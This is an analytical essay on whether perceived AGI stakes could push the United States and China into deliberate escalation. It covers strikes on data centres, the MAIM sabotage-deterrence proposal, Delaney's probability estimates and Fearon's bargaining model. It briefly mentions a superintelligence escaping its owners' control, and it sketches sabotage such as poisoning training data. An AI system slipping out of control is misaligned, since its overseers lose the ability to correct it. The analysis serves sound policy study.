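# Perceived Decisive Stakes of AGI as a Cause of Deliberate Escalation

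## How attacks on AI infrastructure could lead to a wider war

AI infrastructure means the data centres, chip plants, power supplies and laboratories that companies and governments use to build and run advanced AI. A state that feared what a rival would do with such AI could try to destroy the rival's infrastructure before the rival finished developing it. Specialists worry most about attacks between two nuclear-armed states, in practice the United States and China, and fear that the fighting would spread beyond the data centres.

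An attack on AI infrastructure could lead to a wider war in two ways. The state under attack might misread the strike as the first move against its nuclear forces. Even without such a misunderstanding, leaders on one or both sides might knowingly risk a larger war rather than lose the race for advanced AI, because they believe it will decide who dominates the world. Strategists have studied the first possibility since the Cold War, but the second is a newer worry.

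### What leaders might fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the research organisation RAND and a University of Pennsylvania centre commissioned, each use their own. Most describe a system that can do valuable tasks at least as well as a person, across a general range of work and with some autonomy. For the arguments about war, it is enough to define AGI roughly as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every domain that matters strategically.

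A government would most fear a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses this term for a state's ability to get the outcomes it prefers through every lever of power and to hold that position indefinitely. Nuclear weapons make such an advantage very hard to achieve, because the state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. Some writers suggest that AI could make this possible by designing new "wonder weapons" or mounting devastating cyberattacks. Patell and Guest call these capabilities speculative and think it far from clear that such an advantage will ever be possible.

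Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception and argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. Leaders who think a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them in a single blow may attack first, even if no AI could provide that power. The stakes that matter here are therefore perceived stakes, meaning what leaders believe they would gain or lose from the outcome of the AGI race, whether or not they are right.

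### From spying to missiles

The least conspicuous option is espionage, in which spies or hackers copy a rival's work or learn how advanced it is but damage nothing. A cyberattack goes further and destroys or disables something. In 2024, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data in a data centre with ties to the Russian military. Covert sabotage also aims to cause damage, while hiding who did it. A saboteur might degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI system, so that the system is late or worse than intended. Kreps and colleagues mention assassination as another covert possibility. Kinetic strikes, which use physical force such as missiles or drones, are the most conspicuous option. One much-discussed proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would deter bids for sole AI dominance with threats drawn from most of this range.

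What happens after an attack depends partly on how obvious the attack is. A government would soon know who had fired a salvo of missiles at it, but after a failed training run it might not know whether it had suffered an attack or a software fault, let alone whom to blame. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists limited visibility, difficult attribution and unclear red lines among the ways AI development differs from nuclear weapons.

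Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iran used Shahed drones to attack two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Another one in Bahrain also suffered damage, though it is less clear that Iran was aiming at it. According to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before. The strikes were part of Iran's retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on its military and leaders in February, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*.

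Iranian state television said Iran attacked the data centres because they supported the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *AI Militarization, Data Centers, and the New Architecture of Risk*. The attack was part of a war already under way, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, so the episode is weak evidence about AGI. It does show that a government at war will treat commercial computing as a military target.

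There are reasons to expect more attacks on AI infrastructure. Armed forces increasingly put their data and models on the same commercial cloud that hospitals and banks use, and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that this sharing makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target. The Intercept (2026) applied the same reasoning to the data centres being built across the United States. The computers that support one state's armed forces may also be in a neutral state, so attacking them could widen the war. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this danger.

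### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

In 2004 the US Air Force sponsored a war game in which the conflict escalated out of control, surprising both players and controllers. It then commissioned a study of the problem, *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND. The study defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Because the threshold depends on the participants' perceptions, one side can cross it without noticing. The study also classifies escalation by how it comes about.

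Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in charge intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately takes an action without foreseeing that it will escalate the conflict, usually because the action crosses a line that matters to the other side but that the first side considers trivial or doesn't see. In late 1950, United Nations forces pushed into North Korea after officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing, but later work in Chinese records suggests that the line was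 the 38th parallel, much further south. An adversary's thresholds are hard to identify even with decades of hindsight.

Escalation is deliberate when leaders know that a step could or will widen the conflict and take it because they expect, or at least hope, to end up better off. The standard example is Germany's adoption of unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Germany hoped to cripple the British war economy, but risked angering neutral states and pushing them towards the enemy.

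Training and good command arrangements reduce accidental escalation. Better information reduces inadvertent escalation, since leaders who learn where the other side's threshold lies can choose not to cross it. The main tool against deliberate escalation is deterrence, which means convincing an opponent that escalating will do it more harm than good. Deterrence has a weakness that matters a great deal for AGI. According to RAND, an opponent who thinks the stakes are high will accept more harm, so threats of punishment will deter that opponent less.

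A real conflict can involve more than one kind of escalation. In 1940, German bombers hit London by accident, and Britain deliberately bombed Berlin in response. Leaders may also recognise that an act could be escalatory but misjudge the risk so badly that the result looks more inadvertent than deliberate. An example would be a government that bombed a data centre expecting a diplomatic protest and ended up in a war.

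### How conventional war can threaten nuclear forces by mistake

Barry Posen made the classic argument that a conventional war could lead to inadvertent nuclear escalation, first in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) and then in the book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). He considered how a purely conventional war in Europe would affect Soviet nuclear forces. NATO would want to suppress Soviet air-defence radars, which would weaken Moscow's warning system. It would also attack Soviet ballistic missile submarines in the Arctic, which would erode Moscow's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Soviet leaders might then fear that the United States would soon be able to disarm them, and feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons while they still had them. Posen presents this pressure as a natural result of conventional fighting,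 which could arise without anyone wanting a nuclear war or starting one by accident. It was also hard to relieve through talks, because Soviet leaders could hardly announce that a conventional war would leave them open to a first strike.

Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, focuses on the systems that monitor and control nuclear weapons: early-warning satellites, radars, transmitters and communication aircraft. He calls these systems entangled when they serve both nuclear and non-nuclear operations, or when non-nuclear weapons can threaten them. For example, if American defences kept stopping Russian conventional missiles fired at Europe, Russia might attack the US early-warning system that cues those defences. Because the same system detects nuclear launches, American leaders could wrongly conclude that Russia was preparing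 a limited nuclear strike, an error Acton calls misinterpreted warning. They might also fear losing the sensors with which they hope to limit the damage of a nuclear war, and act before that "damage-limitation window" closed. Chinese or Russian leaders might interpret American strikes on their own dual-use systems as the start of a campaign to disarm them. In all these cases, Acton thinks nuclear threats or conventional strikes deep inside the other country are more likely than nuclear use, but still dangerous.

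The Pentagon's 2019 report on Chinese military power, quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, acknowledged that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missile forces could inadvertently degrade its nuclear command and create pressure to use its nuclear weapons before losing them.

Acton's full academic article, *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), adds a danger that applies directly to AI projects, which is that the target of cyber espionage may mistake it for a destructive attack. In a later preface, Acton clarifies that he does not believe the United States could actually eliminate China's or Russia's ability to retaliate. He argues that American decision-makers might escalate to preserve the option of trying, partly because they might not understand how badly it would work. So even in the standard account of inadvertent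 escalation, a mistaken belief about what a technology can do can lead to escalation.

### Do the old arguments cover data centres?

These arguments apply less clearly to AI infrastructure. A data centre that only trains models does not watch for missile launches or pass on orders to fire, so destroying it would not stop a country from detecting an attack. But militaries are putting AI to work, and the line between civilian and military data centres is blurring. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that how escalatory an attack on an adversary's AI infrastructure would be depends on how integral the AI is to the adversary's military capabilities. If a country ran its intelligence analysis, or part of its command system, in the same buildings as the training run an attacker wanted to stop, Acton's argument would apply almost unchanged. The argument gets weaker the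 more separate the two are.

If a state trained its frontier models away from its nuclear systems and told its rival which sites were which, a strike on the training sites should be less likely to look like a strike on the nuclear ones, though this may not solve the problem.

This reasoning assumes that leaders would escalate only because they had misunderstood something, but Patell and Guest raise the possibility that they would escalate deliberately, with a full understanding of the situation. Foreign governments might worry that the United States would use an AI-enabled decisive advantage to threaten their country's survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", and might consider nuclear war a risk worth taking to prevent it. Learning that the data centre had no nuclear role would not calm these leaders, because they care about the loss or gain of the AI itself. If leaders think AGI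 decides everything, whether Posen's and Acton's arguments carry over to data centres may matter less than it seems. If they don't, that would remove one cause of escalation but leave this one in place.

However, the challenge depends on an adversary holding several strong beliefs. In the hardest case that Patell and Guest consider, an adversary is sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would want to use the advantage to trample others. Real leaders might doubt any of these claims, and each doubt makes a desperate gamble less attractive. The writers whom Patell and Guest cite differ dramatically in their estimates of how likely a preventive conflict is.

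### The strike and what comes after it

Much of the disagreement turns on which decision a writer has in mind, because a wider war takes at least two.

The first is one state's choice to strike. This would usually be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no enemy attack is imminent. The government weighs the future it expects if it does nothing against the war it might start. It could misjudge the facts, for instance by overestimating how close the rival is to AGI, but the attack would still be deliberate.

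After the strike, the victim can absorb the loss and rebuild, retaliate in kind, or hit something else. The attacker must decide whether to stop or, if the first strike failed, to strike again. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* distinguishes between escalating to improve one's position in the fight and escalating to signal that worse may follow, and a victim could do either. It also notes that as losses mount, thresholds that once looked forbidding become easier to cross. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several open problems at this stage, including how a state could keep its retaliation narrow and make that clear to the other side, perhaps by demonstrating that it would hit only data centres and never cities.

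A good explanation of why a state would attack AI infrastructure may tell us little about how the victim would respond. If the attacker thinks AGI will be decisive and the victim does not, the victim may see the attack as the loss of some very expensive buildings and respond in proportion. If the beliefs are reversed, an attacker with ordinary military reasons, as Iran had in March 2026, might destroy something that the victim's leaders regard as their country's whole future, and provoke a response far out of proportion to what it thought it had done. That would be inadvertent escalation in the textbook sense, because the attacker did not realize it was crossing the victim's threshold, even though the victim responded deliberately and no nuclear system was near the target.

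Both routes to a wider war can also occur in a single crisis. A government might order a strike because of what it believes about AGI, knowingly accepting the risk that the other side will mistake the strike for an attack on its nuclear forces.

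## The case that the stakes alone could drive escalation

Several writers describe a path to war that leaders would take because of their beliefs about AGI. Given those beliefs, their reasoning would be quite sensible. This path doesn't require the kind of misreading that Posen and Acton feared.

### From belief to war

Escalation could start with the belief that AGI, or the superintelligence that might soon follow it, would bring lasting dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of why leaders might think so. It describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that goes into building their successors. Suppose one system does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.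 A three-month lead would then equal about two and a half years at the old pace, and the leader could use it to develop weapons. The paper's examples include sensors that find hidden submarines and missile defences that stop any retaliation. A state with enough of these might hold what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" on power.

Leaders must also expect the winner to threaten their state's survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." They say American promises to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney argues that other countries' sovereignty would depend on a rival's goodwill, because nobody could make a dominant state keep promises it made before becoming dominant. Political scientists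 call this a commitment problem. Even a rival that isn't hostile might lose control of its superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues also count as a threat to everyone else's survival.

American rhetoric adds to the problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". A reader in Beijing or Moscow could fairly take that as a threat. Private companies do most of the work on AI, but that may not matter much to rival governments. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

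Katzke and Futerman reason that if a state could still deter its rival after the rival had built superintelligence, the rival would not have a decisive advantage. Anyone who believes in the advantage must therefore also believe that force works only before superintelligence is built. A government that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can hope to build more missiles next year, but in a race to superintelligence next year may be too late. Attempts to protect AI projects could bring this deadline forward. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and they warn that even rumours of such work could alarm a rival.

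A government that accepts all this has to compare two dangers. Katzke and Futerman give an example about building superintelligence that also applies to attacking a rival's project. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its own system would escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if Washington holds back, which it considers equally bad. A state that puts its own survival first would go ahead, even though doing so puts everyone's survival at risk.

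Their example can be extended to a strike in place of the American project, though they do not calculate this themselves. Let d be the chance of subjugation if leaders wait, w the chance that a strike brings nuclear war, and s the chance that the strike removes the threat. If leaders rate nuclear war and subjugation as equally bad, the chance of either outcome after a strike is w + (1 − w)(1 − s)d, and they should strike when that is smaller than d. With d at 20 per cent and w at 10 per cent, this requires a better than 44 per cent chance that the strike removes the threat. Leaders could reach this conclusion without wanting a nuclear war or thinking one impossible, because they fear the alternative more. The result depends heavily, though, on rating the two outcomes as equally bad and on believing that d is as high as 20 per cent.

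An attacker could also hope to keep the fighting small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it could launch a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons. Both sides would want to avoid an all-out exchange, so American nuclear retaliation would not be certain. Katzke and Futerman add that non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because leaders may think a non-nuclear attack is less likely to provoke a full response.

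The war widens only if the state that was attacked refuses to back down. Writers have said least about this step, but the same beliefs support it. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reverse the usual roles, imagining China on the verge of superintelligence, and conclude that the United States might rationally threaten sabotage. If leaders in Washington would fear a Chinese lead that much, they would presumably be slow to give up their own after an attack, especially if the attacker's laboratories were still running. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues raise a related difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state gains very little by giving in, because it loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme under threat or has it destroyed.

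So the victim rebuilds. It may also strike the attacker's data centres in retaliation, or the forces that attacked it, to prevent another strike. The attacker, which has already risked war once, now sees the threat returning from an angrier rival, and each side knows what the other is doing and why.

### What the argument does without

Leaders in this chain fear that a future AI could defeat their nuclear deterrent, and they know that the war might end in nuclear use. Both can be true even if the data centre shares no infrastructure with a nuclear command system.

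Delaney generally favours openness about AI capabilities, but he concedes that a government that learned more about a rival's progress could become more worried and more inclined to fight. This suggests that misunderstanding is not the only possible cause of escalation.

In practice, once missiles are involved, the effect of the stakes is hard to separate from confusion about whether an attack is nuclear. Delaney notes that China apparently cannot use its long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles for a strike that Washington would know to be non-nuclear. A Chinese missile heading for a data centre in Texas would therefore cause that confusion. The argument from stakes alone works best for sabotage and cyberattacks, which can do serious damage without the launch of anything that looks like a nuclear weapon. It also works for shorter-range conventional strikes. In both cases, any further escalation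 would have to come from the victim's response.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of this reasoning and draw a fairly hopeful conclusion from it. If rivals will attack any project that threatens to dominate them, governments should expect the attack and not start the project. This is the reasoning behind MAIM, whose name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other after being attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, with no treaty needed, because data centres are easy to spy on and hard to defend.

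*Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage carried out mostly by spies and hackers. An agent might tamper with training data, or malware might make chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. The paper calls missile strikes "likely unnecessary" but includes them on its ladder of possible responses, below a top rung of large-scale attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep a crisis on the lower rungs, it recommends that governments agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a consumer chatbot. It also recommends that governments not fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable.

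Rehman and colleagues object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive" and that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They agree that bad intelligence is dangerous, but say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and exists whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. They write that "if states are rational, and if cooperative measures are not implemented, escalation is unavoidable." They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

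This is probably the boldest statement of the view that the stakes alone are enough to drive escalation. It supports that view better than it supports the proposed remedy of announcing threats in advance. If rational states are bound to escalate, the remedy works only if announcing threats makes states less likely to carry them out. The main support for that is an analogy with nuclear deterrence that Hendrycks and Khoja themselves treat as loose. They stress that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM means disabling a project before it succeeds.

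Other critics doubt that a rival would have time to react. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that an intelligence recursion could finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections would let governments set earlier red lines. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed willing to test the threshold.

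If a government races ahead anyway, Hendrycks and Khoja say that its rivals should escalate in stages, showing each time that they are willing to go further. If the government then hardens its data centres and refuses to negotiate, they argue, its rivals will have proof of its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify those steps. Their scheme is designed to avoid war, but it still calls for deliberate escalation if deterrence fails.

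### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman use similar premises to argue against a different group, those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that the reasons to race are also reasons for China or Russia to attack.

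They see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of a great-power war, and doubt all three. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing. The United States might hide its progress, though electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would all give clues. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it need not attack. That would require a very close race, which would leave no spare time for safety work, even though supporters of a fast American programme promise a safety margin as one of its benefits.

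Secrecy also makes escalation more likely, because keeping spies out of the American project would take away China's best alternative to force. If spies can get in, China can steal the results and keep up, so the United States gains little by racing. Putting everything in one heavily guarded site would give an attacker a single target.

The authors conclude that the choice between racing and restraint is a trust dilemma. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those payoffs, a government should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above eight in nine. (Holding back is worth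 10 times the chance that the rival also holds back, while racing is worth 2 times that chance plus 1 times the chance that the rival races.)

The eight-in-nine threshold comes from invented payoffs and would fall quickly if leaders valued sole possession of superintelligence at much more than the assigned payoff of 2. Someone who wants to race would say it is worth much more, and that the risks of war and lost control are smaller than Katzke and Futerman suppose. Hendrycks and colleagues object for different reasons. They think militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that governments would break any treaty that lacked verification and a threat of force. Katzke and Futerman agree that verification is needed but are more optimistic about getting it.

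Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states falling behind in a race to radically transformative AI regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The result is some evidence for the argument, but players in a game are told that the technology is transformative and face no real losses if they misjudge.

### Who thinks war is likely

Patell and Guest compare writers' judgments of how likely a preventive conflict is, placing Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette at RAND at the low end. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the typical outcome of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence is "extreme escalation", but in their example Beijing condemns the project as a severe escalation and no shot is fired. They are confident in predicting sabotage but much less confident in predicting missile strikes.

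Katzke and Futerman think it likely that rivals would threaten or attempt military intervention against a state-run project, given the assumptions of the race, and say this could lead to a great-power war. Delaney sees a "significant risk" of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and says that working through the argument made him think war more likely. Much of his worry rests on his estimate that a country that built superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. One reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses emerging too gradually to provoke anyone.

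Patell and Guest, who doubt that a decisive advantage is achievable, say only that escalation is possible. They write that adversaries could see the risk of nuclear war as "a price worth paying to avoid an existential threat to their sovereignty". But even a rival that believed a decisive advantage was achievable might not fight. Its leaders might think the lead would be temporary because they would catch up in AI or find some other strength. Enduring a few bad years could then make more sense than starting a war. On the practical side, Patell and Guest consider whether Washington could reduce the fear by demonstrating restraint.

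Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are also cautious. They expect policymakers who have never dealt with a superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and they doubt that an attack could reliably eliminate a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Still, they think either might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger would be greatest if one side could plainly see the other's AI systems improving themselves at an accelerating rate. On this view, the case that the stakes alone could drive escalation could be weak for years and then become strong rather suddenly.

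### Delaney's estimates

Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker, and gives his own probability for each.

The first is that Chinese leaders will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. He puts the probability of this at about 70 per cent. China watches American AI closely, and he expects progress to be slow enough for China to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will ever become superintelligent, and nuclear weapons would be very difficult to neutralise.

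Delaney estimates about a 60 per cent chance that China attacks if its leaders expect disempowerment. He counts only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, ranging from cyberattacks and assassinations to high-altitude nuclear detonations that would wreck electronics across the United States. He considers the milder options much more likely. Mistrust of American intentions raises the chance of an attack, while fear of retaliation and the hope of copying American models quickly enough to stay close lower it. The United States might also expand its computing power so gradually that no particular moment seemed to demand an attack. He adds that hitting American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

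Finally, he estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down once attacked. Voters care more about avoiding a world war than about dominating China, and Beijing might offer to limit its own AI in return. But Washington might think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing. Washington might also continue its work underground, or hawks might prevail because giving in would look weak.

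Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives Delaney's headline figure of about 25 per cent for the probability that threats or attacks slow AI by at least six months. His figures also imply a probability, which he does not state, for the case that matters most here, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. The table gives the probability of every branch.

| What happens | Arithmetic | Probability |
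|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not carry out an effective attack | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China attacks and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | about 25% |
| China attacks and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | about 17% |

The 17 per cent is not a probability of war, because it includes a hacking campaign that Washington answers with hacking of its own while work on AI continues. It also leaves out some dangerous cases, such as a missile strike that delayed American AI by only three months, which would fall into the 28 per cent.

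The definitions also overlap. An attack counts only if it delays American AI by six months, and Delaney also describes the final outcome as a six-month delay. Read literally, the first two claims are enough to produce that outcome, which would give 42 per cent instead of his 25.

The inputs are one person's careful guesses about how governments would respond to a technology that doesn't exist yet. Moving each figure by up to ten points can change the last branch from 17 per cent to anywhere between 9 and 28. The guesses also depend on one another. Delaney calls his three claims "largely independent", but he also says China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. If Beijing predicts Washington well, it will mostly attack when Washington would back down, which makes the last branch less likely. Delaney points out that if Washington expects both the attack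 and its own retreat, its best strategy may be not to race visibly at all.

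## Why fully informed states might still fight

Delaney tries to estimate what governments would do. Political scientists who study the causes of war ask whether fighting could ever make sense for leaders who know the facts and calculate carefully. If it never could, every war over AGI would require a mistake, and the stakes alone could not cause a war.

### Why a bargain should beat a war

Both sides lose something in a war, whoever wins. Two states that know roughly how a war would end could agree on that result in advance and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) calls it the central puzzle about war that states sometimes fight anyway, and he illustrates it with two players dividing $100. They can fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth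 $30 to each player on average ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same holds for unequal opponents. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning can demand more, but some deal still beats war for both sides as long as war harms them at all. Fearon concludes that several familiar explanations of war, such as the absence of a world government or a rival's growing strength, are incomplete because they don't explain why the two sides can't find such a deal.

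He accepts that rational leaders may miss it because of private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Delaney points out that satellite images reveal roughly how much AI computing capacity a rival has, but it is much harder to learn from afar which algorithms the rival is running. A war that began this way would still depend on somebody being misinformed, so it can't show that the stakes alone are enough to cause war.

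States might also see sole control of superintelligence as a prize they cannot divide. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because states can usually add side payments or link one dispute to another. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if the prize is indivisible, both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the destruction. Such lotteries fail because the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

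### The commitment problem

Nothing would make the loser of such a lottery keep its word, which is the same commitment problem that Delaney sees in a future dominant state. Fearon uses this problem to explain preventive war. A rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it offers generous terms for the future. But both sides know that it will demand better terms for itself once it is strong.

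In this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects the rival to invade later. In the case of AGI, China's leaders could be quite sure that the United States would never invade and still expect to lose every later dispute, over Taiwan, trade or anything else. Neither government has misjudged the other's motives, and their agreement about who is gaining power is part of what makes fighting attractive.

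Patell and Guest argue that AGI would make promises harder to believe, because a penalty that looks severe today might mean little to a state with a decisive advantage. For example, a government could stake its reputation on a promise, but other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, and a dominant state might not have to care. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either. And if AI made its owner enormously rich, a large sum pledged as security could become trivial.

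Patell and Guest also worry that intentions might change. Officials leave office, and those who remain may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. This risk is in addition to Fearon's problem, which arises even if intentions stay the same.

The threat of future punishment often helps people cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly. Fearon describes two gunslingers for whom this threat fails. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. No sheriff can enforce a truce, and a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate. A state that expected to lose its ability to retaliate once its rival had superintelligence would be in much the same position.

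### When the declining state fights

Fearon works out exactly when a declining state would attack. In his model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever, and value each period δ times as much as the one before, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.9, all the periods together are worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

In each period the rising state demands a share of the prize. The declining state can accept or fight, and the winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. The rising state would win a war in the first period with probability p₁ and a war in any later period with probability p₂. War imposes a one-off loss of c on the declining state.

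If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

If the declining state waits, the rising state will use its new strength to demand as much as the declining state will tolerate. The declining state will then get only what a later war would have brought it, (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. The most the rising state can offer in compensation is the entire prize in the current period, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c] to the declining state.

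The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both values by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms gives the condition for war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the two sides are evenly matched now, so that p₁ is 0.5. If the rising state's chances improve only to 0.55, the left side is 0.495 − 0.5, which is negative, and the declining state never attacks, however small c is. If they improve to 0.6, the left side is 0.04 and the declining state attacks whenever c is below 4, a large loss given that everything the two states will ever divide is worth 10.

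If the rising state becomes certain to win (p₂ = 1), it will later take everything. The declining state then compares 5 − c from fighting now with the single period, worth 1, that it gets by waiting, and it attacks if c is below 4. The formula doesn't apply in this case because it works only while the rising state's later demand, p₂ + c(1 − δ), is no more than the whole prize, and with p₂ at 1 the demand would be more. Using the formula anyway would give the wrong result that the declining state attacks at any cost below 40, four times the value of the whole prize.

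A rise in the rising state's chance of winning to 60 per cent makes the declining state willing to accept the same losses in a war as a rise to 100 per cent does. This odd result comes from the assumption in Fearon's model that the rising state makes all the offers, which lets it push the declining state down to the value of fighting. At 60 per cent, the declining state still has a 40 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10, which is worth 4 on average. If the war would also inflict losses of 4 on it, its threat to fight is worth nothing.

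The result changes if the declining state makes the later offers. It then has to give the rising state only enough to prevent a war, which is p₂ − c′(1 − δ), where c′ is what a war would cost the rising state. It keeps the rest, and the condition becomes:

δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)(c + δc′)

War requires c + 0.9c′ to be below 0.4 when p₂ is 0.6, and below 4 when p₂ is 1. The table assumes that both states have the same war costs.

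| Rising state's chance of winning | War if the rising state makes the later offers | War if the declining state makes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 now, 0.55 later | never | never |
| 0.5 now, 0.6 later | cost below 4 | cost below about 0.2 |
| 0.5 now, 1 later | cost below 4 | cost below about 2.1 |

The result depends on how much leverage the declining state will have left. A state that expects to be weaker but still able to bargain has little reason to start a war. A decisive strategic advantage would remove both kinds of leverage in the model, since the rising state would be sure to win (p₂ = 1) at almost no cost (c′ near zero). The right to make offers would then be worthless, and the declining state would again attack at any cost below 4. But if the declining state could still impose a cost of 5 on the winner, for instance with surviving nuclear weapons, 0.9c′ would be 4.5 and the condition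 for attacking could not hold, however low the cost.

Perceived stakes also affect c, because Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what the war could win. The more leaders think AGI is worth, the smaller c is for the same destruction. But with even odds, fighting now is worth at most 5 before costs, so no leader in this model would choose a war sure to destroy more than half of everything at stake.

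### Large and rapid shifts in power

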